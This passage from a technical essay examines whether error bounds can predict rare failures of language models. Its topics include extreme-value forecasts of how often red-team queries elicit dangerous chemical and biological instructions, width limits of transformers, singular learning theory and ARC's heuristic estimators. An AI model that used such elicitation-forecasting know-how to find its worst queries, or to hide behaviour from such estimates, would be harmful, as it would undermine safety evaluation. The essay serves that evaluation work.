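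The success at small probabilities makes sense because each correction to a neuron's firing probability contains the Gaussian density at the neuron's threshold. This density shrinks along with the probability, so the absolute error shrinks too. But each correction also multiplies the density by a polynomial that grows with the threshold, as in the kurtosis correction, so a method with a fixed number of cumulants should eventually fail at higher thresholds, where the probabilities are even smaller.

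These accuracy figures are measurements on 205 random seeds. The theorems for cumulant propagation do not guarantee them, because they don't cover ReLU or the final threshold, and they bound only the absolute error. If we set the unknown constant to 1, the bound for third-order cumulants at width 256 allows a typical error of 0.00024, more than 100 times the two-in-a-million probabilities that the method estimated well. A guarantee for rare events would need to bound the relative error, and for a deployed model it would also have to cover trained weights.

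### Extrapolating from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small set of test queries to predict the worst query in a much larger set. The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, $p$, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular behaviour. A query that never produced the behaviour in testing may still have a small $p$, and a larger set of queries is likely to include some with a larger $p$.

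The method converts each query's probability $p$ of producing a harmful output into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Its main assumption is that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above $\psi$ decreases linearly with $\psi$. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to higher scores.

Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least one in a thousand. Making the group ten times smaller has halved $-\ln p$, from 13.8 to 6.9. On a straight line, it halves again with each further factor of ten, so the probability should be at least 3 percent for the top 1 in 10,000 and at least 18 percent for the top 1 in 100,000. A behaviour that looks negligible in 1,000 queries could therefore be common for the worst query in 100,000.

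The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. If the maximum of a sample, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as the sample grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the line is approximately straight. The general theorem gives no rate of convergence, and convergence can be slow. For the maximum of $n$ standard normal variables, the error of the Gumbel limit falls only as $1/\ln n$, so going from 1,000 variables to a million halves it.

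Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Anthropic's Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence.

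The forecasts differed from the actual values by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50, and 72 percent were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute errors were all below 0.02, but absolute error is not very informative for probabilities this small. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten.

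The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72 percent of the time and were off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. This suggests that the highest scores contain information about the tail that a fit to the whole distribution misses.

In all this evidence, the test queries and the later queries came from the same distribution. People trying to break a model will change their queries in response to what works, and Jones and colleagues did not test such changes. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so it depends heavily on which queries are in the test set. The forecasts have no uncertainty estimates.

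Extreme value theory therefore provides, at best, a limit theorem with no convergence rate, and only if the scores belong to the assumed family. Confidence in a particular forecast has to come from the accuracy of earlier forecasts. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test set. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 test queries to billions means extrapolating by a factor of a million or more, and the line could bend anywhere beyond the range they tested.

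## The search for a small parameter in trained transformers

Most large language models are transformers, the networks for which people most want error bounds. A transformer represents each token of a text by a list of $n$ numbers, the token's state, and updates the states over $L$ layers. Each layer has a perceptron block, which processes every token separately, and an attention block, whose $H$ parallel heads move information between tokens. For every token, each head computes a query and a key, both lists of $C$ numbers, where $C$ is called the key dimension. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, called a score, determines how much information the first token takes from the second.

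A theory could treat any of these dimensions as large. The table gives their values for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 after training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its dimensions are public and its shape is common, though newer open-weight models outperform it. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that designers of language models often keep the width near 100 times the depth.

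| Candidate | Value | Error it might control |
|---|---|---|
| 1/width | 0.00006 (1/16,384) | Difference from an infinitely wide network |
| 1/number of heads | 0.008 (1/128) | Random variation in the heads' combined output |
| 1/key dimension | 0.008 (1/128) | Non-Gaussian attention scores |
| 1/depth | 0.008 (1/126) | Difference from a differential equation |
| Depth/width | 0.008 (1/130) | Non-Gaussianity that builds up over layers |
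| 1/training tokens | $6\times10^{-14}$ | Remainder of large-data expansions |
| Active features/width | 0.006, for 100 active features | Interference between features |

These numbers are all small, but that doesn't guarantee a small error. An error of order $1/\sqrt H$ would already be 9 percent, and any of the constants could grow during training.

### Transformers before training

Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023), in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*, calculated how the typical signal size changes from block to block in a random transformer. They worked to leading order in $1/n$, with further corrections of order $1/C$ from attention. They left out the finite-width corrections, which they said would quadruple the paper's length, because they only wanted to know how initial weights and learning rates should scale with width. For an untrained transformer, their result gives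 the rate at which the error shrinks but not the constants, and it applies to an average over weights.

For Gaussian weights, we can work out one of the $1/C$ corrections exactly. Before each block, layer normalisation rescales a token's state to a fixed length, so the entries of its query and key are independent Gaussians. The score is

$$A=\frac{1}{\sqrt C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}q_c\,k_c .$$

The product of two independent standard normal variables has variance 1 and fourth moment 9, so its excess kurtosis is 6. The excess kurtosis of the score is $6/C$, where $C$ is the key dimension, which gives 0.047 at $C = 128$. Large width therefore doesn't make the scores Gaussian unless the key dimension grows too.

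The ratio of depth to width matters much less in transformers than in plain networks. In a transformer of width $n$ with $L$ blocks, all of them perceptron blocks with ReLU and $4n$ neurons, normalisation makes each block add a random vector whose distribution doesn't depend on anything that came before. Ignoring the starting state, the final state is a sum of $L$ independent vectors, and each entry has excess kurtosis $3.75/(nL)$. With Llama's width and depth this is about two in a million, compared with 0.12 for a plain ReLU network of the same shape. More layers make the state more Gaussian, unlike in a plain network. This calculation leaves out attention and holds only before training.

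### When attention heads become identical

Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, also studied training, using the dynamical mean-field theory Bordelon and Pehlevan had developed for simpler networks. They found the result depends on which dimension goes to infinity.

If the key dimension $C$ grows while the number of heads stays fixed, training with stochastic gradient descent remains stable only if the attention scores are divided by $C$ instead of the usual $\sqrt C$. The random initial scores then have a typical size of $1/\sqrt C$, so every head starts by spreading its attention almost evenly. Changes to the scores during training average over many entries, so they are nearly the same in every head. In the limit, all the heads in a layer compute the same thing, which makes the layer equivalent to one with a single head. In vision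 transformers trained for 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5M, a set of about 5 million small images, the variance of attention across heads fell as $1/C^2$ with this scaling but did not fall with the usual one.

If the number of heads $H$ grows while the key dimension stays fixed, the heads remain different from one another. Each behaves like an independent draw from a common distribution that changes during training, and only their combined effect becomes predictable. Bordelon and colleagues used the averaged output of their widest models as a stand-in for the infinite limit and measured the squared difference between it and the outputs of finite models. Early in training, this difference fell as $1/H$, as expected, but it fell more slowly with $H$ as training went on.

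Large models mostly follow the second route. The Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights have 32, 64 and 128 heads respectively, all with key dimension 128. But in all three, groups of heads share their keys and values, so each layer has only eight independent sets of them. For that part of the network the small parameter is 1/8, and it doesn't shrink as the models grow.

Like the theory for simpler networks, this one assumes a fixed number of training steps and gives no error bound. It also covers only stochastic gradient descent, while most language models train with a different optimiser. Bordelon and colleagues remark that large networks in practice are generally not close to their limits.

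### A bound for trained attention

Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, do prove a bound for the usual optimiser, AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. As depth and the number of heads grow, the network approaches a system of differential equations with an error of order

$$\frac1L+\frac{1}{L^{1/3}\sqrt H}.$$

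With Llama's dimensions this is 0.026 before multiplying by the constants. An earlier result for transformers had $\sqrt{\ln(L+1)/H}$ as its second term, which would be 0.19.

The error is a root mean square over the random initial weights, but the bound holds uniformly over all inputs in a bounded region, including inputs outside the training data. The constants don't depend on the length of the text. The proof relies on the shrinking of the weights. Without it, extending the existing arguments to attention would give a bound that grows triply exponentially with the number of training steps $k$. At $k=2$, $e^{e^{e^k}}$ already has more than 700 digits.

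The theorem covers a simplified transformer with no perceptron blocks, no normalisation, and no causal mask, which models that write text one token at a time need to prevent a token from using later tokens. It also assumes that the output of every attention block is divided by $L$, whereas standard transformers add it at full size. Dinan and colleagues calculate that the squared size of the state in a standard transformer grows in proportion to the number of blocks, so before training, the last of Llama's 252 blocks changes the state by about $1/\sqrt{252}$, or 6 percent. This is closer to the $1/\sqrt L$ scaling of residual networks, in which noise remains in the limit, than to the theorem's $1/L$ scaling.

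### Do networks of different widths agree?

Even without a theorem, experiments can test whether $1/n$ works as a small parameter. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of increasing width and compared their losses, individual predictions and internal representations. They used maximal-update scaling, which preserves feature learning, and took the widest network as a stand-in for the infinite limit.

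Image networks trained on one pass through CIFAR-5M were nearly indistinguishable from wider ones at a width $n$ of 128. ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, needed a width of about 512 over four passes. Transformers trained on one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, needed about 4,000. In the image networks, the signals entering the neurons became clearly non-Gaussian during training, but their distribution was the same at every large width. So $1/n$ can be a good small parameter for how far a network is from its infinite-width limit, even when Gaussian closure fails in that limit.

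The agreement got worse with training. On the harder tasks, narrower networks kept up for a while and then fell behind, and wider ones kept up for longer. Part of the gap came from random variation between networks, which averaging removes. But the average of many narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, so most of the gap was systematic bias. When networks repeated the same data many times, their training-set performance did not converge even at the largest widths.

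Llama is four times as wide as the Wikitext transformers needed to be, but it was trained on roughly 150,000 times as much text. Since the necessary width increases with training, these experiments can't show that Llama is wide enough. Vyas and colleagues also widened their transformers by increasing the key dimension at a fixed number of heads, which makes the heads become identical. The Llama models are not widened this way.

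*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026), a paper on networks that process the weights of other networks, gives the error relative to the infinite-width limit as $O(1/\sqrt n)$ for width $n$ under maximal-update scaling. For Llama, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.008. The results of Vyas and colleagues suggest that the constant multiplying $1/\sqrt n$ grows with training, and nobody has measured it for models trained on trillions of tokens.

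### Small exponents

Comparing one width with the next can be misleading if the error falls slowly. Suppose the error at width $n$ is proportional to $n^{-0.1}$. Doubling the width then reduces the error by only 7 percent, so two networks that differ by 0.01 could both be about 0.15 from the limit.

Language models may be in this situation. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, is proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.076. Doubling the width at a fixed depth quadruples the number of weights but reduces the loss by only 10 percent. Halving the loss would take a network nearly 100 times as wide.

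This formula assumes that the loss eventually reaches zero, but no model can predict text perfectly. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula in which the loss has a floor of 1.69, and the part above it due to limited size falls as the number of weights to the power −0.34. Doubling the width then removes 38 percent of that part, which is much more than under the earlier formula but less than the 50 percent that an error of order $1/n$ would give. Any estimate of how close a model is to its limit therefore depends on a floor that can only be extrapolated.

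If we extend Hoffmann's formula to 405 billion weights, the part of the loss due to limited size is only about 0.046 nats per token. There could still be serious errors with an average that small, since giving one token in a hundred a probability 100 times too low would be enough to produce it.

### What a transferred learning rate shows

People who train large models often tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and reuse them on a large one. This works if the best settings don't change with size, and many researchers take such transfer as a sign that models of different sizes are close to a common limit.

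The evidence for depth depends on how each block's output is scaled. Dey and colleagues multiplied it by $L^{-\alpha}$ and trained transformers with between 2 and 128 layers on 300 million tokens. The best learning rate stayed the same across depths for $\alpha=1$ but not for $\alpha=1/2$ or for unscaled blocks. In a larger study of models with up to 1.9 billion weights, compared with maximal-update scaling for width alone, $\alpha=1$ reduced training computation by 12 percent at the best shape and 34 percent at 179 layers. It also kept networks near their best efficiency even when they were only about 10 times as wide as deep.

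Greg Yang and colleagues had argued earlier that transfer across depth was not truly possible for any $\alpha$, and preferred $\alpha=1/2$ because it lets different layers learn more diverse features. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) says that transfer at $\alpha=1$ appears uncontested and that the other cases are unsettled. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) also reports transfer across both width and depth with $\alpha=1$. It explains transfer by treating finite models as discretisations of an infinite one, so two models near the same limit behave similarly.

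Two models can share a best learning rate without being near any limit. For example, if widening a network lowers its loss by the same amount at every learning rate, the best learning rate never moves, however large the improvement. The loss is also flat near its minimum, so a small error in the learning rate raises the loss only in proportion to the square of that error. Dey and colleagues found that their models became much less sensitive to the learning rate when they trained on more tokens per weight, which makes a successful transfer weaker evidence that the models are near a limit.

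*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) distinguishes three gaps. The loss gap is the difference between the best loss at width $n$ and at infinite width. The hyperparameter gap is the distance between the best settings at those widths. The transfer gap is the increase in loss when an infinitely wide model uses the narrow model's best settings instead of its own. Near a well-behaved minimum, the transfer gap is proportional to the square of the hyperparameter gap. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) explains that transfer counts as fast when the best settings converge quickly enough relative to the model's performance. Transfer can therefore be excellent while the model is still far from its infinite-width limit. The same paper calls longer training a major challenge for learning-rate transfer, and agreement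 across widths also fails with longer training.

Bordelon and colleagues found similar learning-rate transfer in their vision transformers whether they divided the attention scores by $C$ or by $\sqrt C$. The heads were becoming identical in one case but not in the other, so learning-rate transfer did not reveal the difference. A bound on behaviour would have to limit how much the outputs themselves can differ.

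### Data, sparse features and rare skills

Some critics object that wide limits ignore the data. Rules for initial weights and learning rates work much the same for meaningful text as for random characters, so they can't explain anything a model learns because the text is meaningful.

The mean-field theories are a partial answer, because their equations explicitly contain the training examples and targets. The solution therefore depends on the data, and the limit can include whatever the network learns from them. But solving the equations already takes too much computation for networks and datasets much smaller than a language model's, so the limit doesn't make a language model easier to predict.

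Sparsity is a candidate that comes from the data. Many interpretability researchers think that a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. Suppose $k$ features are active with strength 1 and their directions are random in $n$ dimensions. Measuring an inactive feature with a dot product then gives a spurious strength of about $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 100 active features and Llama's width, this is 0.08. But if the model has a million features, the largest spurious value among them will be about 0.4, which is easy to mistake for a weakly active feature.

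This calculation is valid only if feature directions are random, and training may put related features close together. The number of active features is also uncertain. Researchers usually estimate it with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, and the researcher influences how few. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that such tools impose their own cutoffs, which may not match the structure the model has learned.

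Rare skills are a problem for any small parameter justified by average loss. Suppose a model masters the $K$ most common skills and fails at the rest, and the $i$th most common skill comes up with frequency proportional to $i^{-1.5}$. The total frequency of the skills it lacks is then roughly proportional to $K^{-0.5}$, so the average loss falls smoothly as $K$ grows, by about 29 percent with each doubling. But when $K$ doubles, the model goes from complete failure to complete success on the skills ranked between $K$ and $2K$, while its performance on the others doesn't change. Whether the model has a skill needed once in a billion tokens makes no visible difference to the average loss.

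Vyas and colleagues compared individual predictions, which is a better test than comparing losses, but they summarised the results as a root mean square over a test set, which can also miss rare cases. Gibson and Reisinger's theorem addresses the objection more directly because it covers every input in a bounded region, however rare. It would help with a rare skill only if the whole bound, including its constants, were small enough to be useful.

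### The large-data expansion of singular learning theory

Instead of a large network, one can start from a large number of training examples $N$. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes Bayesian learning in this limit. Its central quantity is the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data after averaging over all its possible weights. For large $N$,

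$$F(N)\approx N\ell_0+\lambda\ln N ,$$

where $\ell_0$ is the smallest achievable loss and $\lambda$ measures how much room there is around the best weights. If the loss curves upwards in every one of $d$ directions, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. In a neural network, many combinations of weights give the same function, so $\lambda$ can be much smaller.

The online essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the theorem but disputes that it explains measurements on real networks. The theorem keeps the number of weights fixed while the number of examples $N$ goes to infinity, and in the worst case $N$ may need to be exponential in some power of the number of weights. Llama was trained on about 39 tokens per weight.

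The essay also argues that the expansion is fragile. For a single weight $w$, the loss $w^4$ gives $\lambda=1/4$, but $w^4+0.001\,w^2$ gives $\lambda=1/2$, because the second term dominates close to zero. When $N$ is below about a million examples, the two losses are practically indistinguishable, and the free energy behaves as though $\lambda$ were $1/4$ for both. An almost singular loss can therefore look singular over a wide range of $N$, even though the theorem's limit gives $\lambda=1/2$.

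With many weights, there may be no such range. The essay's main example is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The difficulty depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. The theory's prediction requires a clear gap between values that are effectively zero and values that are large. The essay reports that in trained networks the $i$th largest value falls roughly as $i^{-0.3}$ to $i^{-0.5}$, which leaves no gap. With an exponent of 0.4, 82 percent of the values above any cutoff exceed it by less than a factor of two. According to the essay, even the predicted dependence on $N$ is then wrong.

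Its other example is a network that learns addition on a clock face. In a mean-field theory that agrees with experiments on this network, the leading term of the free energy depends on the distribution of weights across neurons rather than on any single singular point.

As part of the defence, the essay notes that worst-case requirements often do not matter in practice, and that researchers have used estimates of $\lambda$ to track real changes during learning. It proposes keeping those measurements and describing them in the language of thermodynamics, without assuming that the expansion holds. The essay omits much of the mathematics behind the matrix example, so its strongest claim is hard to check. If the claim is right, $1/N$ is a genuine small parameter in a regime that large models never reach.

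### Ordering effects by scale

Greenspan and colleagues argue that researchers trying to simplify a trained network should look for scales in what the network has learned, rather than use width and similar settings. They model this approach on renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to average over fine details and track how the remaining description changes.

The central limit theorem is a simple example. Suppose we add two independent copies of a random variable, divide by $\sqrt2$, and repeat with the result. Each step multiplies the cumulant of order $r$ by $2^{1-r/2}$, so the mean grows, the variance stays the same, and the fourth-order cumulant halves, falling to about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under such a step and irrelevant if it shrinks. Knowing how fast the irrelevant quantities shrink lets us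 bound the error from ignoring them. But these rates assume the copies are independent. If they are identical, as with neurons that have all learned the same thing, the distribution keeps its shape and nothing becomes negligible.

Nobody knows what the renormalisation steps should be for a trained network. Greenspan and colleagues suggest ordering features by how much variation they account for, or by the length of text over which they persist. They want a guarantee that disturbances in the neglected details can't change a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount once the coarse description is known. Such a guarantee would cover deliberate attempts to hide information in those details, which a good average fit doesn't. Renormalisation is attractive because physicists also use it on systems with no clear gap between large and small effects.

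For trained transformers, this guarantee is still a goal. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous versions to come first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and they acknowledge that networks may lack the stable end points that make the method powerful in physics. In the meantime, they suggest disturbing the neglected directions and measuring the effect on behaviour. This can show that a description is wrong, but like any sampling method, it may miss the rare disturbance that matters.

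*Renormalization Redux* describes one author's hope for a mixture of methods, like the one physicists can use for a semiconductor, where they treat the few nearest impurities one by one and all the distant ones as statistical noise. For a network, this would mean working out in detail the few circuits that produce a particular behaviour and treating everything else as a nearly Gaussian background. The size of the background's higher cumulants would then be the small parameter, and it would have to be established separately for each behaviour.

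## Whether refining a heuristic argument can make it controlled

For trained transformers, nobody has found a small parameter that comes with a useful error bound. Another approach is to start with an uncontrolled estimate and correct it whenever someone finds a reason to. Christiano and colleagues proposed this in 2022, but no one has shown that the corrections shrink, or even that each one helps. A later conjecture, the matching sampling principle, would, if true, provide a guarantee by comparing the estimate's error with the error from sampling.

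### Revising an estimate

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and outputs a best guess of the quantity given those arguments. Christiano and colleagues modelled it on a proof checker, a program that decides whether a proof is valid. A proof checker cannot establish a statement until it receives a valid proof, but a heuristic estimator always outputs a number, even with no arguments.

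ARC illustrates a revision with a small logic circuit. Its three inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it computes

$$(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2)\ \text{AND}\ (x_2 \text{ AND } x_3).$$

Each inner gate outputs 1 with probability 1/4, so presuming independence gives 1/16 for the whole circuit. Suppose we then add the argument that both gates use $x_2$. When $x_2$ is 0, the output is 0. When $x_2$ is 1, the output is 1 only if $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both 1, which has probability 1/4. The revised estimate is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac14=1/8$. The correction of 1/16 is the covariance of the two gates, and 1/8 is the true answer because the circuit has no other shared inputs.

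Christiano and colleagues list several properties that a good estimator should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. If someone proves that a quantity can't be negative, there should be a corresponding argument that keeps the estimate from being negative. They knew of no algorithm with all the properties they wanted. Their best attempt lets someone specify which correlations to track, but it often produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

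### Convergence, rates and bounds

For a circuit, one can easily guarantee that revisions eventually reach the right answer, because one can always compute the output for every combination of inputs. This takes 8 evaluations for three binary inputs and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. A useful guarantee would have to relate the error to the amount of computation, or bound the error after each revision.

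Another example from ARC shows why such a bound is hard to get. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. Before any roots are calculated, the best guess is 4.5 per digit, or 90 in total, while the true total is 78. The digit for $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the digit for $\sqrt{102}$ is 4, which brings it back to 90.

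Suppose someone calculates all twenty digits but reports only the nine that are 5 or higher. Every reported digit is correct, but the estimate rises to 109.5, further from the truth than the original guess. Reporting only the other eleven digits would lower it to 58.5. Christiano and colleagues therefore don't require every argument to improve the estimate. They note that a valid argument can make an estimate worse by chance, and someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them.

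Selection also invalidates the obvious error bar. If the eleven unreported digits were independent and uniformly distributed, their sum would have a standard deviation of about 9.5, but the estimate of 109.5 is 31.5 above the true total of 78. A bound that allows for selection is much wider, because the missing digits could add up to anything from 0 to 99, which puts the total between 60 and 159. This interval contains 78, but it is proved from the range of a digit, without using the heuristic estimate.

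Christiano and colleagues want any convincing heuristic argument, such as the one about twin primes, to have a formal version that keeps the estimate close to its value whatever other arguments are added. This would protect against misleading arguments, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. Their evidence that heuristic reasoning works comes mostly from its record in mathematics. After sampling from a list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory, they guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, partly because they judged the arguments themselves.

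### Measuring what remains unexplained

A small revision doesn't show that an estimate is nearly right. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a circuit with eight inputs whose final gate is an OR of two halves. Both halves use the same inputs and consist of AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. The output is TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

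If the two inputs to a circuit's final OR gate are treated as independent and evenly balanced, the estimated probability that the circuit outputs TRUE is 75 percent. Comparing the positions of the NOT gates in the circuit's two halves reveals a correlation of −0.125 between those inputs, which raises the estimate to 78 percent. Every AND gate in one half also corresponds to an OR gate in the other, which makes one half the exact negation of the other. Accounting for this raises the estimate to 100 percent. The second revision, of 22 percentage points, is larger than the first, of 3. The series for the quartic integral and high-order cumulant propagation in narrow networks also have later terms that are larger than earlier ones.

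Surprise accounting measures how much of a phenomenon an explanation leaves unexplained. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The total surprise is that of the coincidences the explanation relies on, plus that of the phenomenon given the explanation.

| What one has noticed | Estimated chance of TRUE | Bits for the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
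| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 75% | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 78% | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 100% | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Counting the bits in the explanation prevents cheating. A list of all 256 outputs would leave nothing unexplained, but it would take 256 bits.

ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation used to produce the phenomenon. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. In this circuit, the designer had to match 23 two-way choices, or 23 bits, which equals the final total. Someone who didn't know how the circuit was made could easily have stopped at 107 bits, since the last improvement had been less than a tenth of a bit.

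Surprise accounting also requires knowing the phenomenon in advance. We can calculate the unexplained bits here only because we know that the output is always TRUE. For a trained network, we could measure its average loss and look for an explanation with low total surprise. But if we are estimating an unknown failure rate, we can't use this method to calculate the estimate's error.

### Unpredictable errors

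ARC's 2024 paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* proposed another requirement, the principle of unpredictable errors. If the available arguments already show that an estimate is probably too low, the estimator should have raised it.

One way to formalise the principle uses nested estimates. Let $\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)$ be the estimate of $Y$ given a set of arguments $\Pi$, and let $\Pi'$ be a subset of $\Pi$. Iterated estimation requires

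$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\big)=\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi').$$

In the example with square roots, someone who knows only the digit for $\sqrt{101}$ estimates the total at 90.5. They should also expect their estimate to average 90.5 after they learn the next digit. But a program could satisfy this requirement by recognising nested estimates and treating them as a special case. The requirement also places few constraints on estimates of simple quantities, because even its simplest consequences involve the estimator's own code.

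ARC therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with a true average over a distribution of quantities $Y$. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor $X$, such as another estimate, if

$$\mathbb{E}_Y\big[(Y-\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi))\,X\big]=0.$$

When an estimate is accurate with respect to $X$, adding a multiple of $X$ to it cannot reduce the mean squared error. This removes a predictable bias but doesn't limit the remaining error, which can still be large. For example, if $Y=2c_1+3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent standard normal variables, the estimate $3c_2$ has an average error of zero and is accurate with respect to itself. Its typical error is still 2, while the typical size of $Y$ is 3.6.

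Even this modest property was hard to achieve. ARC first considered the average product of $n$ jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero. For four variables with covariances $\Sigma_{ij}$, it is

$$\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{34}+\Sigma_{13}\Sigma_{24}+\Sigma_{14}\Sigma_{23},$$

with one term for each way of pairing the variables. With 20 variables there are about 655 million terms, so it is natural to let each argument supply the sum of some of them. To combine two partial sums accurately, one can use linear regression over random covariances. If one argument supplies the first two terms above and another supplies the last two, the regression estimate is two-thirds of the sum of the two arguments, because they share a term. If they shared no terms, one would simply add them.

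In general, the weights in the regression depend on how many terms the arguments share. ARC proved that calculating the weights exactly is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. Sampling can estimate the overlaps, but the number of samples needed can grow exponentially. ARC left open whether a better approximate method exists.

The second problem was the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and column. For a 2×2 matrix with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, it is $ad+bc$. ARC considered three estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of the whole matrix:

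$$R=\tfrac12(a+b)(c+d),\qquad C=\tfrac12(a+c)(b+d),\qquad S=\tfrac18(a+b+c+d)^2.$$

For independent standard normal entries, linear regression without a constant term gives the combination $0.8(R+C)-0.4S$. If $a=10$ and the other entries are zero, this equals −5, but the true permanent is 0, and a matrix with nonnegative entries can't have a negative permanent. The combination $RC/S$ gives 0 here and is never negative when the entries are nonnegative, but it isn't accurate over any natural distribution of matrices. ARC rejected accuracy as the right way to formalise the principle because of these two problems, and it hasn't found a satisfactory replacement.

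### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC moved its focus from how an ideal estimator should behave to how accurate it should be for a given amount of computation. Running a network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs gives an average squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an estimator can do equally well by working from the network's structure.

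Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$. The input has two parts, a context $c$ and a part $x$ over which we want to average. ARC conjectures that every architecture has an estimator $\mathbb{G}$ with the following property. For any weights $\theta$, there is an advice string $\pi$, whose length is at most a constant times the length of $\theta$, such that for every $\varepsilon>0$ the estimator runs in at most a constant times the time needed for $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and

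$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The random context rules out the trivial solution of putting the answer in the advice. With a context of 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ answers, far too many to list.

The estimator must also be mechanistic. Suppose a heuristic argument gives an average output of 0 for a network with $n$ input bits, and the estimator then finds that the output is 1 on a hundred inputs. A mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$, because the argument gives no reason to expect the same output on other inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC has only an informal explanation of "mechanistic", so the conjecture isn't yet a precise mathematical statement.

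ARC's case that refinement can make a heuristic argument controlled starts from the idea that if a network's average output differs from a heuristic estimate by more than chance allows, there must be a structural reason. Advice given to the estimator can describe this reason, and the estimator can calculate whatever is left. For example, suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but its output depends on only ten of them, in an apparently random way. The advice identifies the ten bits, which leaves 1,024 cases. With time for 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the cases and count the rest as 50/50. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for random sampling with the same number of runs.

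This argument is plausible, but it assumes that any structure that matters has a description about as short as the weights, and that an algorithm can use that description quickly. The evidence so far comes from special cases. ARC reports algorithms that match sampling for several random problems, including the permanent of a matrix whose entries are independently 1 or −1. Wu and colleagues proved a version of this result for wide random networks. None of these algorithms needs advice, because the problems are random and have no learned structure. For trained weights, ARC has reported only partial progress, on networks with a trained second layer.

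If the conjecture is true, the user can make $\varepsilon$ as small as the computing budget allows, whatever the network's width or depth. The error bound has no unknown constant, but the running time does. The bound applies to the average error over contexts, so the estimate could be poor for a particular one.

Matching sampling would not be enough for rare events, because an estimator could meet the guarantee and still take as long as sampling does to estimate them. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in the worst case will do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit, but the conjecture doesn't imply this.

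### Learning the advice during training

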